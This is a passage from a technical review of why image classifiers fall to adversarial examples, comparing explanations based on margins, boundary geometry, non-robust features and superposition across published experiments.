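The rule requires an upper limit on the slope, which measurements of real attacks do not provide. Yun and colleagues point out that the slope measured between any two inputs is only a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope anywhere. For an ordinarily trained convolutional network, Tsuzuku and colleagues found that a calculated upper limit gave a safe distance about 40 times shorter than the one implied by the steepest slope they could find anywhere. Replacing that steepest slope with the steepest one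 found near each image lengthened the implied distance by 13%. The shortest attacks they found were 1.8 times as long as this last estimate, so in that network the margin and the slope near the image together predicted the length of an attack to within a factor of about two.

### Two networks with the same safe distance

The following two networks are equally easy to attack.

| | Network A | Network B |
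|---|---|---|
| Margin | 10 | 0.1 |
| Lipschitz constant of the score difference | 100 | 1 |
| Safe distance | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Most that a change of length 0.1 can move the score difference | 10 | 0.1 |

Suppose each network has a direction in which the score difference changes at the maximum rate all the way to the decision boundary. A change slightly longer than 0.1 in that direction then alters the label in both networks. A is no easier to fool than B, even though its score difference moves a hundred times as far. A third network with A's constant of 100 but a margin of 1,000 would withstand any change up to length 10, even though an attack of a given length could move its score difference as far as A's.

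If the displacement at the last hidden layer is below the minimum needed to change the label, the label therefore cannot change. Displacement alone does not explain why a label changed, because an explanation must also account for why the margin was small enough for that displacement to close.

### Margins in trained networks

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, argued that small margins are the main cause of errors under very weak attacks. They found that for small values of ε, the limit on the change to each pixel, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to ε in linear classifiers, deep ImageNet networks, and even a network trained on randomly shuffled labels. With ε at one fifth of the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can record, the ImageNet networks lost 10 to 25 percentage points of accuracy.

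They, too, estimated how large an attack each image needs by dividing its lead by the slope. In more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks with limits below 50 brightness steps, the runner-up was the first class to overtake the winner. The share of images with a lead below some small value was roughly proportional to that value, as it would be if the scores were random numbers. So doubling the size of a weak attack roughly doubles the number of images whose lead it can close.

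This explains the shape of the curve better than its height. The number of images that fail at a given ε depends on each image's lead relative to its slope, and Cubuk and colleagues replaced each image's slope with an average. They also suggest that larger attacks may work by a different mechanism.

The margin rule also limits how far past the boundary an attack can push an image. If an attack of length ε changes the label, the new label's lead can be at most L × ε. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit to reject any image whose lead is small enough for an attack to have produced it. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, with attacks up to a Euclidean length of 0.5, one of its detectors also rejected 93.6% of unaltered images. By the detector's estimate of the slope, nearly all of these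 images had leads no larger than an attack could create, as one would expect if the boundary is close to almost every image. Adversarial training lowered the rejection rate for unaltered images to 32.2%.

### Why the boundary might be close

Several groups have proposed reasons for a close boundary that do not require an attack to displace representations unusually far.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed the argument that adversarial examples arise because many tiny changes add up in high dimensions. With more pixels, an attack adds more to a neuron's weighted sum, but so does the image, so the ratio need not grow. They enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels on a side by interpolation, and fooling a linear classifier on 99% of the digits took a change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes. This objection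 does not hold in general, since Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues later found that less distortion is enough to fool modern networks at higher resolutions. Tanay and Griffin also described images on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each image was noise, and the right half was black for one class and white for the other. The classifier learned to ignore the noise, so changing its answer required visibly changing the right half.

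In their own explanation, the boundary tilts along directions in which ordinary images hardly vary. Suppose each image consists of two numbers, u and v. Dogs have u = 1 and cats have u = −1, while v is close to 0 for both and typically varies by only 0.001. A sensible classifier would use the sign of u, but one that uses the sign of 0.02u + v labels ordinary images just as well, because v is far too small to outweigh 0.02u. Its boundary is almost parallel to the line that joins the dogs and the cats. An attacker can make this classifier label a dog as a cat by lowering v by slightly more than 0.02, although dogs and cats are 2 apart. The classifier doesn't magnify this change, because its largest gain is almost exactly 1.

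Tanay and Griffin produced such tilts on the 3s and 7s by varying regularisation, a penalty that keeps a classifier from fitting its training data too closely. The weight vector was within about 4 degrees of the line between the average 3 and the average 7 under strong regularisation, and about 83 degrees from it under weak regularisation. Weakening the regularisation also made the attacks faint and noise-like, as they are for deep networks. They suggested that deep networks' adversarial examples also come from overfitting, but they tested only linear classifiers.

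Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, apply a similar idea to deep networks. Natural images occupy a low-dimensional surface in the space of possible pixel values. According to their model, training first pulls the decision boundary close to this surface, then makes shallow dents in the boundary so that each training image ends up on the correct side. The shortest way across the boundary leads off the surface, which would explain why the change looks like noise rather than like the new class.

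In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples with Small Hamming Distance*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) give an earlier geometric argument based on how many input values change, regardless of how much each one changes. They consider a ReLU network with m classes and an attacker who can change only m input values. Near any image, a square matrix maps changes in those values to changes in the m class scores. This matrix is almost always invertible, so the attacker can calculate how to move all the scores in any direction. Each short step may switch some ReLU units, so the attacker recalculates the matrix after each one but keeps changing the same m values. Changing one extra value helps the attacker get past points where the procedure would otherwise stall.

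On a small MNIST network, the method could give a handwritten 7 the scores of any other digit by changing 11 of the 784 pixels, but not by changing 10. However, the argument lets each pixel value change without limit, even beyond black or white, and the paper notes that it does not carry over to Euclidean distance. It therefore explains attacks on a few pixels better than the faint changes across a whole image that most research is about. It also does not show that a small internal change is enough to alter the label, since the attacked 7 ended up with exactly the scores of a different digit.

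A close boundary can also be hard to notice. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) analysed two classes whose members lie in overlapping balls of radius 1. In one case, the centres are 0.1 apart and a flat boundary runs halfway between them. In 10,000 dimensions, nearly every point in a ball is close to the centre when measured along any one direction, so the classifier mislabels fewer than one point in 100,000. A typical point is only about 0.05 from the boundary, but random noise of length 0.5 typically moves it 0.005 towards or away from the boundary.

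Networks that the group trained to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes behaved similarly, even with random changes ten times as long as the adversarial ones. In a real adversarial example, the new label is wrong, since an altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog. The mathematical model doesn't capture this. Its classes are close together, so a point that crosses the boundary is more likely to belong to the other class, and the new label is reasonable.

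### Closeness and sensitivity as one fact

A defender of the internal-change hypothesis can reply that "the boundary is close" and "the network is sensitive" describe the same fact in different units. Multiplying the tilted classifier's score by 50 gives u + 50v, which labels every image as before but raises the margin for a dog from 0.02 to 1 and the largest gain from 1 to about 50. The same classifier therefore appears to have a close boundary at the original scale and to magnify changes at the new one. Dividing all of network A's scores by 100 likewise gives it network B's margin and constant.

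A ratio of two gains avoids the problem of units. Suppose two ordinary images from different classes are 20 apart in pixel distance, and each has a margin of 10 in network A. Going from one to the other changes the score difference by 20, an average gain of 1. An attack that closes the margin over a distance of 0.1 has an average gain of 100. In network B, the two gains are 0.01 and 1, so the ratio is again 100. In general, for two images with equal margins, the ratio is D ÷ 2d, where D is the distance between the images and d is the distance to the boundary. So whenever the boundary is close compared with the distance between classes, the score difference changes far more per unit of input change under the attack than it does under a real change of class.

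The boundary accounts partly support this reply. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel call the short distance a direct consequence of the large gradient. In an extreme example, Tanay and Griffin rescaled the digits before training so that they varied equally in every direction. This enormously magnified some directions in which the digits had hardly varied. The resulting classifier had a test error of only 1.5%, but its adversarial examples were about 10⁻¹⁸ from the originals in pixel distance.

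The equivalence holds for the score difference but not for the hidden layers. If (u, v) is a hidden representation, the attack on the tilted classifier moves it by 0.02, which is 1% of the distance between a dog and a cat. If an earlier layer had multiplied v by 50, the same attack would have moved the representation half that distance. The boundary accounts therefore show that the displacement can stay small until the last step. This weakens the size claim for hidden layers, and also the cause claim wherever it requires a large hidden displacement.

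### Different images with the same scores

A network can also fail because its scores don't change when they should. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this with an invertible network, meaning one whose input can be calculated from its final layer. That layer has as many values as the input, and the first 1,000 are the ImageNet class scores. The classifier ignores the rest, which the paper calls nuisance variables. The network's error rate was 29.5%, about the same as a ResNet-18's.

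The researchers combined the class scores from one image with the nuisance variables from another and ran the network backwards on the combination. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the same 1,000 class scores as the first. They could pair almost any visible content with any set of scores. To check that this was not limited to invertible networks, they altered images until a standard 152-layer ResNet gave them nearly the same scores as an image of something else, and found the same failure.

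Only the values that the classifier uses stayed the same, although the paper describes this as changing an image's content without changing the hidden activations. An invertible network never gives two different images the same complete representation, so the nuisance variables, which also contained information about the class, had to change. In a simpler test with points on two spheres, the ordinary classifier was 100% accurate on normal data, but the researchers could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's output. A second classifier that used only the nuisance variables did not have this weakness. Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the class but not for using all the available evidence.

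These image changes are large and visible, so they are not evidence for or against the claim that small changes move representations far. They do bear on the proposed remedy of reducing sensitivity, because the scores do not move at all and the answer is still wrong. Low sensitivity alone is therefore not a sensible goal. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* makes the same point with a classifier that gives every input the same output, which makes it perfectly stable but useless. A defence has to reduce the network's response to irrelevant changes while preserving its response to relevant ones.

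### One image with another's representation

*Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016) provides some of the clearest evidence that a faint change to an image can move its representation very far. The researchers altered a source image to bring its representation at a chosen layer as close as possible to that of an unrelated guide image, rather than to produce a wrong label. They let no colour value change by more than 10 brightness steps out of 255, and the guide was never visible in the result.

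On CaffeNet, a network similar to AlexNet, the attack removed about 88% of the distance between the source and the guide in the last hidden layer. Only 8% of the altered images stayed closer to their source than two images of the source's class typically are to each other. The network gave 95% of the altered images the guide's label, though the attack did not target any label. In 71% of cases, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in the training data, so a detector that looks for unusual representations would have little to detect.

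The attack moved representations much less in early layers. At the second convolutional layer, the same pixel limit let it remove only about a third of the distance, so the growth of the change through the layers seems to matter for this kind of attack. The attack worked about equally well in the last hidden layer of a network with random weights, if each layer's weight vectors were at right angles to each other, so the effect does not depend on training. It often failed on handwritten digits and other low-resolution images unless the researchers allowed pixel changes large enough to make the guide visible.

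Sabour and colleagues also tested whether near-linearity could explain the result. They replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source image and optimised the attack on that. This attack left at least 80% of the original distance, while the normal attack reduced it to 50% or less in most of the layers tested. Controlling thousands of hidden values depends on the network's nonlinearity much more than changing the label does.

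Altering the label takes far less internal change than imitating another image. The researchers compared their attack with one that searches for the smallest change needed to produce a wrong label. They measured what share of the units active for either the original or the altered image were active for both.

| Layer | Overlap after imitating another image | Overlap after only changing the label |
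|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 78% | 94% |
| Convolutional 3 | 60% | 85% |
| Convolutional 5 | 33% | 70% |
| Last hidden layer | 12% | 39% |

The comparison shows that the label can change while much more of the original activation pattern remains. It doesn't show which attack is more efficient, because only the label attack minimised the size of its input change.

The imitation attack supports the size claim in part, because it suggests that faint input changes can move representations unusually far, but it does not show that ordinary attacks do so. For the cause claim, the experiment shows that moving a representation to where a guide's representation lies usually produces the guide's label. The researchers did not move representations equally far in directions that should leave the label alone, so the result is evidence that the label depends on where the representation ends up, but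 not that it depends on how far the representation moves.

### Sensitive neurons and stable recognition

Primate vision offers another test of whether sensitive internal units make recognition unstable. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) ran adversarial attacks on neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that loosely corresponds to a network's last hidden layer. They recorded from 21 sites, each covering a small group of neurons.

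The researchers could not calculate gradients through a brain, so they trained an artificial network to predict each site's response and attacked the network instead. They showed the monkey the original and altered images for a tenth of a second each, counted the neural spikes, and used the results to improve the network for the next day. Over six days, the attacks became much more effective. The measured sensitivity is still a lower limit, because the network remained imperfect.

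To compare neurons with artificial units, Guo and colleagues divided the largest response change they could produce by the standard deviation of the response over ordinary images. In a standard ResNet-50, small attacks changed the responses of single units by more than ten standard deviations on average. The monkey's neural sites were about ten times less sensitive, and units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the monkey's sites.

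The sites responded to very small changes in an image. The weakest attacks had a Euclidean length of 1, which is a smaller change than turning a single pixel from black to white. People asked to spot these attacks were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At an average length of 4, an attack could make a site respond as strongly to an image from its least preferred category as to one from its most preferred category. At a length of 10, the response rose to 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the most preferred category.

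Primates appear to recognise objects reliably, so the result suggests that recognition can be stable even when units are sensitive. Guo and colleagues propose that primate recognition may be less robust than people assume, or that the brain may correct errors by combining signals from many neurons. They did not test whether the attacks changed what the monkey recognised, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

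The attacks also targeted one site at a time, and a large change in one unit can be a small change in the whole representation. The last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 units. If each is measured in its own standard deviations, the representations of two unrelated images are typically about 64 apart. Changing only one unit by 10 moves the representation by 10, less than a sixth of that distance. This could easily have little effect on a later stage that combines all the units.

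Noise in the neurons may help too. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) studied artificial networks whose units, like biological neurons, respond somewhat differently each time the same input is presented. The noise made the representations of original and attacked inputs overlap and made the networks more robust, but too much of it reduced accuracy on unaltered inputs. Later stages cannot reliably distinguish a displacement from noise when it is small compared with a unit's normal variation, so a system trained with such noise has to rely on larger differences. The monkey results therefore count against inferring from the sensitivity of single units that recognition is unstable, but they do not show what would happen if an attack displaced the whole population of neurons at once.

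## What the internal change consists of

Two displacements of the same length can differ in whether they change the label, so several groups have examined which units' activations an attack raises or lowers, and whether the altered representation resembles that of an ordinary image from the new class.

### Units tied to the old and new classes

Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, ranked the units in a layer by their importance to each class. One of their two ranking methods switches a unit off and measures how far the class's score falls. They attacked five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with 50 steps of PGD and compared average activations before and after.

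| Units important to | Change in successful attacks | Change in unsuccessful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The true class | −33% | −48% |
| The class predicted after the attack | +33% | Same as the true class |
| The remaining classes | +0.2% | −4% |
| No class | −0.2% | −12% |

Successful attacks shifted activation from the true class's units to the wrong class's units. Unsuccessful attacks lowered activation in the true class's units further on average, but the label didn't change, apparently because no other class's units rose enough. This suggests that the content of the change matters more than its size. However, the fall was larger for unsuccessful attacks in only three of the five networks, and images that withstand an attack may have had larger margins to begin with.

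Part of the pattern also follows from how the units are ranked. If a unit counts as important to "dog" because the dog score falls without it, then a higher dog score will usually come with higher activation in such units. Blocking the shift is a better test. Kulkarni and Weng did this by keeping only the 50 units most important to the class that the network initially predicted for a slightly noisy copy of the image. Under their strongest combination of attacks, this raised one network's robust accuracy from 56.1% to 57.9%, while keeping 50 random units gave almost no gain. The 1.8-point gain is small partly because the method keeps the wrong units when the initial prediction is wrong.

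Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, found a similar shift in ordinary ImageNet networks. They made 500,000 attacked images, each designed to be misclassified as one of the ten classes the networks considered least likely. One unit in a VGG-16 responded to birds' heads in ordinary photographs. Among the attacked images, it responded most to other objects, most of which the network now labelled as birds. It did not respond to attacked photographs of real birds. Units for simpler properties, such as colours and textures, followed the visible content more closely.

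Dong and colleagues also measured distances in the last convolutional layer. On average, an attacked image was farther from ordinary images of its original class than those images were from one another, by 7% in AlexNet and 34% in a ResNet-18. It was also 20% to 27% closer to images of the target class than the two classes typically were to each other. If the attack moved the representation roughly at right angles to the differences within the original class, it moved it about 0.4 to 0.9 times the distance between two images of that class. In that case, swapping one photograph of a dog for another would move the representation farther than the attack did, although it would also change the pixels far more.

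### Changes that match no class

Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019), in *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, concluded that attacks do not activate the target class's usual structure. They treated a network as a graph that links each unit to units in the next layer, and defined a link's strength as the size of the unit's activation multiplied by the link's weight. They then used persistent homology, a technique from topology, adding the links to an empty graph from strongest to weakest and recording how the units joined into connected groups.

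Most attacked images produced more links in these groups than the originals did. Gebhart and colleagues found no resemblance between the extra links and those in ordinary images of the target class, which suggests that the attacks did not imitate that class. Much of the original structure also survived. They trained a simple classifier on the link patterns of ordinary images of handwritten digits and clothing, and it was 80% to 89% accurate on such images. It still identified the true class of 70% to 83% of attacked images, all of which the network had mislabelled.

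The two sets of findings differ partly because the researchers measured the change differently. Kulkarni and Weng averaged over many images, so a unit's rise in one image and fall in another would cancel out. An attack could disturb hundreds of unrelated units in a different way each time, and the average would show only the shift between the two classes. Gebhart and colleagues compared the links image by image, so they could detect such scattered changes. They also included every layer, and the original class can remain readable in the early layers even when the final answer is wrong.

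The studies also used different networks. Gebhart and colleagues' networks for digits and clothing had only three filters in each convolutional layer. Kulkarni and Weng used adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training tends to make a network's gradients look more like meaningful parts of objects, so an attack may have to add more of what the new class normally looks like.

In Dong and colleagues' results, the attacked representations had moved towards the target class but were not typical of it. A detector that modelled the ordinary representations of each class ranked an attacked image as more unusual than an ordinary one 82% to 93% of the time, depending on the network. An attack can therefore add enough evidence for "bird" to change the label without producing a representation typical of birds.

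### Features that predict the class but break easily

The units for the wrong class must be responding to something in the altered pixels. Ilyas and colleagues argue that they respond to real patterns that people don't notice. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, meaning it helps predict the label. It is *robustly useful* if that average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. A useful feature that fails this test is *non-robust*.

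The following example shows why a network would learn a fragile feature. Suppose each picture yields two independent, normally distributed numbers.

| | Average for dogs | Average for cats | Standard deviation | Accuracy if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | −1 | 1 | 84% |
| b | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 98% |

The most accurate classifier weights each number by its average divided by its variance, which gives a + 40b and an accuracy of 98.7%. A typical dog scores 1 + 4 = 5. An attacker who lowers b by 0.2 changes the score to 1 − 4 = −3, and the label becomes "cat". The attack has moved b from its typical value for dogs to its typical value for cats, even though the input has hardly changed.

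The classifier multiplies b by 40 because b is small but reliable. Ignoring b would make the classifier robust but lower its accuracy on unaltered pictures to 84%. In this account, the change grows because the classifier has learned the data well. Ilyas and colleagues prove more generally, for two normally distributed classes, that the vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the distance that limits the attacker and a distance that measures change in each direction relative to how much the data vary in that direction.

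### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

To test whether real attacks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set of images that appear mislabelled. They chose a new class for each training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network predicted that class, and relabelled the image to match. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", although a person would still see only a dog. They then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

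The new labels were either random or set by a fixed rule that relabeled every image of one class as the same other class. The fixed rule makes the test harder. If every dog gets the label "cat", the visible shape of a dog predicts "cat" in training, so a network that learns the shape will mislabel dogs in the test.

| Training images | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy on a nine-class version of ImageNet |
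|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images with new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on either dataset. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary images of the new class. Goh (2019) pointed out in *Robust Feature Leakage* that, with random labels, a little of the accuracy could come from robust features, because an attack may slightly alter these too. With the fixed rule, robust features point to the wrong answer, so they cannot explain the results.

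Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile features from the training data. For each training image, they took an unrelated picture and altered it until an adversarially trained network gave both nearly the same representation in its last hidden layer. They gave the altered picture the training image's label. Networks trained on these pictures in the ordinary way were substantially more robust. When the representations came from an ordinarily trained network instead, the new networks were accurate but had almost no robustness. So the vulnerability depends on the patterns in the training data as well as on the network and the training method.

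### Attacks that carry no useful features

An attack can succeed without containing features that generalise. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed attacks to fool one ResNet-18 while ten others still predicted the original class. This constraint should remove any pattern that networks commonly use to recognise the new class. The attacks still fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time and rarely fooled other networks.

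Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with fixed relabelling. A network trained on ordinary PGD images reached 23.7% accuracy on the normal CIFAR-10 test set, while one trained on the new attacks reached 2.5%. The second network had mainly learned to recognise the visible objects and give them the shifted labels, as expected if the attacks contained nothing useful. Both kinds of attack changed each pixel value by at most 8/255, so a limit on the size of the input change does not determine what an attack contains.

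Another of Nakkiran's experiments gives a nearly pure example of an oversensitive network. Each image was entirely black (−1) or entirely white (1), apart from slight pixel noise, so a simple classifier could withstand a change of 0.9 to every pixel. The labels were wrong for 10% of the images. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images. The network was robust after one pass through the training data, but once it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to flip its prediction on almost every test image.

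The data contained no fragile pattern that could predict the class. Nakkiran argues that the network needed a high Lipschitz constant to give nearly identical images different labels. The result supports the idea that excessive sensitivity alone can cause adversarial examples, although the experiment did not measure hidden layers.

In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that some adversarial examples come from such faults. They had claimed only that useful but fragile features are at least partly responsible, so correcting the faults would not remove all adversarial examples. The two explanations are compatible, and the relabelling results are strong evidence that standard attacks use predictive features.

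### How fragile and robust features overlap

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) proposed in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many fragile features are small parts of patterns that people recognise, rather than accidental marks in a dataset that are unrelated to the objects. For example, a network might respond to the texture of a dog's nose, which usually appears together with the shape of a dog. An attacker can imitate the texture with a small change to the image, but adding the whole dog would take a larger change.

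To test this, Springer and colleagues trained networks on attacked, relabelled images, in which only fragile features were useful. They then tested these networks on images built from the representations of adversarially trained networks, in which only robust features should be useful. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than guessing.

| Labels in the training images | CIFAR-10 (guessing: 10%) | Nine-class ImageNet (guessing: 11.1%) |
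|---|---|---|
| Random | 21% to 23% | 24% to 31% |
| Fixed rule | 11% to 14% | 22% to 24% |

The ranges cover test pictures built with networks of different robustness. The fixed rule is again the stricter test, because under it robust features count against the correct answer. On that test, the evidence is good for ImageNet but weak for CIFAR-10, where one result was only about one percentage point above guessing. Some fragile features therefore seem to belong to recognisable objects, but the experiment does not show what share.

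This may also help explain why the activations for an attacked image can look meaningless. An attack that adds many small fragments of a bird, without their usual arrangement, could increase the activations of the bird units while producing an overall pattern that no real bird produces.

### How many small overlaps add up

Superposition is a different explanation for the false evidence. In this view, a layer represents each feature as a direction, and it represents an image as the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. A layer with 51 dimensions can have only 51 directions at right angles to each other. It can store more features if their directions overlap, which causes few problems when only a few features are present at once.

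Suppose such a layer stores 101 features. One feature, the target, points along the first dimension. The other 100 form 50 pairs. The two features in each pair share one of the remaining dimensions and point in nearly opposite directions. Each of the 100 also leans slightly towards the target, with an overlap of 0.1. The next layer reads the target by adding up the contributions along its direction, subtracting 0.3 to suppress stray signals, and applying ReLU.

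If three of the hundred features are present at full strength, they contribute 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 to the target, which the subtraction removes. If an attacker raises all hundred features by 0.1, they contribute 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Subtracting 0.3 leaves 0.7, so the next layer receives a value of 0.7 for the target although it is absent.

| Change, starting from a representation of zero | Displacement | Contribution to the target | Target reading after subtracting 0.3 |
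|---|---|---|---|
| Three features from different pairs at full strength | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All hundred features raised by 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| All hundred features raised or lowered by 0.1 at random | about 1.0 | typically 0.1 in size | 0 |

The attack moves the representation no further than the random change, and less far than the three ordinary features. It succeeds because its effects within each pair cancel out, except for small parts that point towards the target. These parts add up as many tiny pixel changes do in a linear classifier, but here the attacker is adding up overlaps between features.

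### Changing the amount of superposition

Gorton and Lewis tested this explanation in toy models, where they could measure superposition exactly. Each model compressed 100 input features into 20 hidden dimensions and was trained to reconstruct them. When features are rarely present, such a model stores more of them because they seldom interfere with each other. They trained 30 models, varying how often each feature was present from always to 10% of the time, and then attacked the models with input changes 10% as long as the average input.

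Models with more superposition were more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability when the features formed opposite pairs. Making features rarer also changes the test inputs, so superposition was not the only difference between the models. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the relationship look weaker than it is, because rarer features leave fewer ReLU units open to attack.

Gorton and Lewis also intervened in the other direction, by training the models on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. The models became more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. In one example they examined closely, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary model as in the robust one. But the robust models often withstood attacks better than their amount of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the arrangement of the overlaps matters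 as well as their total.

These models reconstruct their inputs rather than classify them, so "vulnerable" here means that the attack greatly increases the reconstruction error. The results therefore show that superposition can make a model's output easier to disturb, but not that the disturbance produces a wrong label.

Gorton and Lewis could not directly control superposition in a real network, so they tested only whether adversarial training changes it. They compared ImageNet ResNet-18s adversarially trained at different strengths. As a proxy for superposition, they used the error of a sparse autoencoder, a network that tries to reconstruct a representation from a small number of directions in a large learned set. When the autoencoder could use the same number of directions, its error was lower for more robust networks.

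Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a reduction in superposition and say they have no other hypothesis. However, adversarial training might also make representations simpler, for example by making them vary in fewer directions. That could make them easier to reconstruct even if the remaining features overlapped as much as before. The ResNet-18 result therefore suggests, but does not show, that lowering superposition would make a real network robust.

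### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied superposition in models that classify inputs. In their artificial task, the inputs form groups, one for each class, and the correct class is the group with the largest total. They could therefore recalculate the correct answer after an attack and count only changes that made the model wrong. The model was linear, and its hidden layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes.

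Let W be the matrix that produces the hidden representation, and let w and w′ be the directions from which the model reads the original and the wrong class. The most effective input change of a given length is proportional to

Wᵀ(w′ − w)

This change alters each input in proportion to how strongly its direction in the hidden layer overlaps with w′ − w, so it can alter inputs for classes unrelated to either label. PGD found nearly the same change, with a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions) of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

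This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because, in a linear model, the formula is the gradient of the difference between two class scores. A gradient-based attack should therefore follow it whether or not the features overlap. A more informative test gave the hidden layer as many dimensions as there were classes. The model then stored the classes at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. With a fixed number of dimensions, robust accuracy fell steadily as the number of classes rose. Another test forced one class to stay at right angles to the others, and attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs.

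The model without superposition had enough room to compare the groups' totals correctly, so any change that altered its answer also altered the correct answer. Removing superposition from an image classifier would not guarantee this, because the classifier could still rely on fragile patterns in the images. Stevinson and colleagues therefore conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

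They then looked for the same effect in vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. They narrowed the layer before the class scores and compared the actual changes in the scores of classes not involved in an attack with the changes predicted from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between actual and predicted changes was 0.89 when that layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

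A strong correlation in the narrowest network is unsurprising, because ten scores that depend on only two numbers cannot vary independently. That network was only 59% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 89% for the one with 10 dimensions. Overlap between classes therefore explains little about how attacks affect uninvolved classes in a CIFAR-10 network with enough dimensions for all ten. Overlap may matter more on ImageNet, where a standard ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions.

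A network's representations can also become confined to fewer directions without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained more CIFAR-10 transformers with increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The number of directions needed to account for 95% of the variation in their representations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This suggests that penalizing large weights can increase interference, although the correlation does not measure how easily an attack succeeds.

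### Superposition and growth through the layers

The explanations based on fragile features and superposition can both be true even if attacks don't move representations unusually far, because neither requires a large total displacement. In the dog and cat example, a small change to b is enough, and whether a hidden layer's representation moves far depends on where the network magnifies b. In the example with 101 features, the attack succeeds while moving the representation less than a few ordinary features do.

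Superposition can still make a change grow. Gorton and Lewis describe how an attacker could use many weak activations in one layer to create false features, which the next layer receives as input. If these false features overlap with others in the next layer, they can help to create more. In the example above, changes of 0.1 produced a false reading of 0.7, so the next layer received a signal seven times as large as any one of those changes. But an attacker who wants several false features must create them all with the same limited input change, so this growth is not guaranteed.

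Gorton and Lewis found some evidence of this process when they used sparse autoencoders to count active features in a ResNet-18.

| Part of the network | Ordinary images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| First group of blocks | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Second group | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Third group | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Fourth group | 126 | 128 | 351 |

Images altered by PGD activated 12% more features than ordinary images at the first convolution and 2.8 times as many in the last group. This is consistent with false features multiplying from layer to layer. However, a count of features does not measure displacement, because hundreds of weak features can move a representation less than one strong feature does. An autoencoder trained on ordinary images may also need more features to describe any unusual representation. Gorton and Lewis did not report the counts for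 random noise of the same size, which would have provided a harmless comparison.

The growth also depends on the attack. FGSM activated more features than PGD at the first convolution, but almost the same number as ordinary images in the last group. PGD's repeated steps may let it build up overlaps in the later layers. Some of the 351 features may have become active only after the label had changed, so the count may overstate how many are needed to cause an error.

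## What happens when networks are made less sensitive

If attacks work by moving a network's internal representations far, a network that keeps this movement small should resist them. Researchers have tried to build one by penalising sensitivity during training, by designing layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs, and by training on attacked images. These networks resist attacks far better than ordinary ones, but none resists every small attack, and most label fewer unaltered images correctly.

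### Penalties on sensitivity

A sensitivity penalty is an extra term in the training loss. An early example comes from Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017. For each weight matrix W, they added

(β ÷ 2) × ‖WᵀW − I‖²

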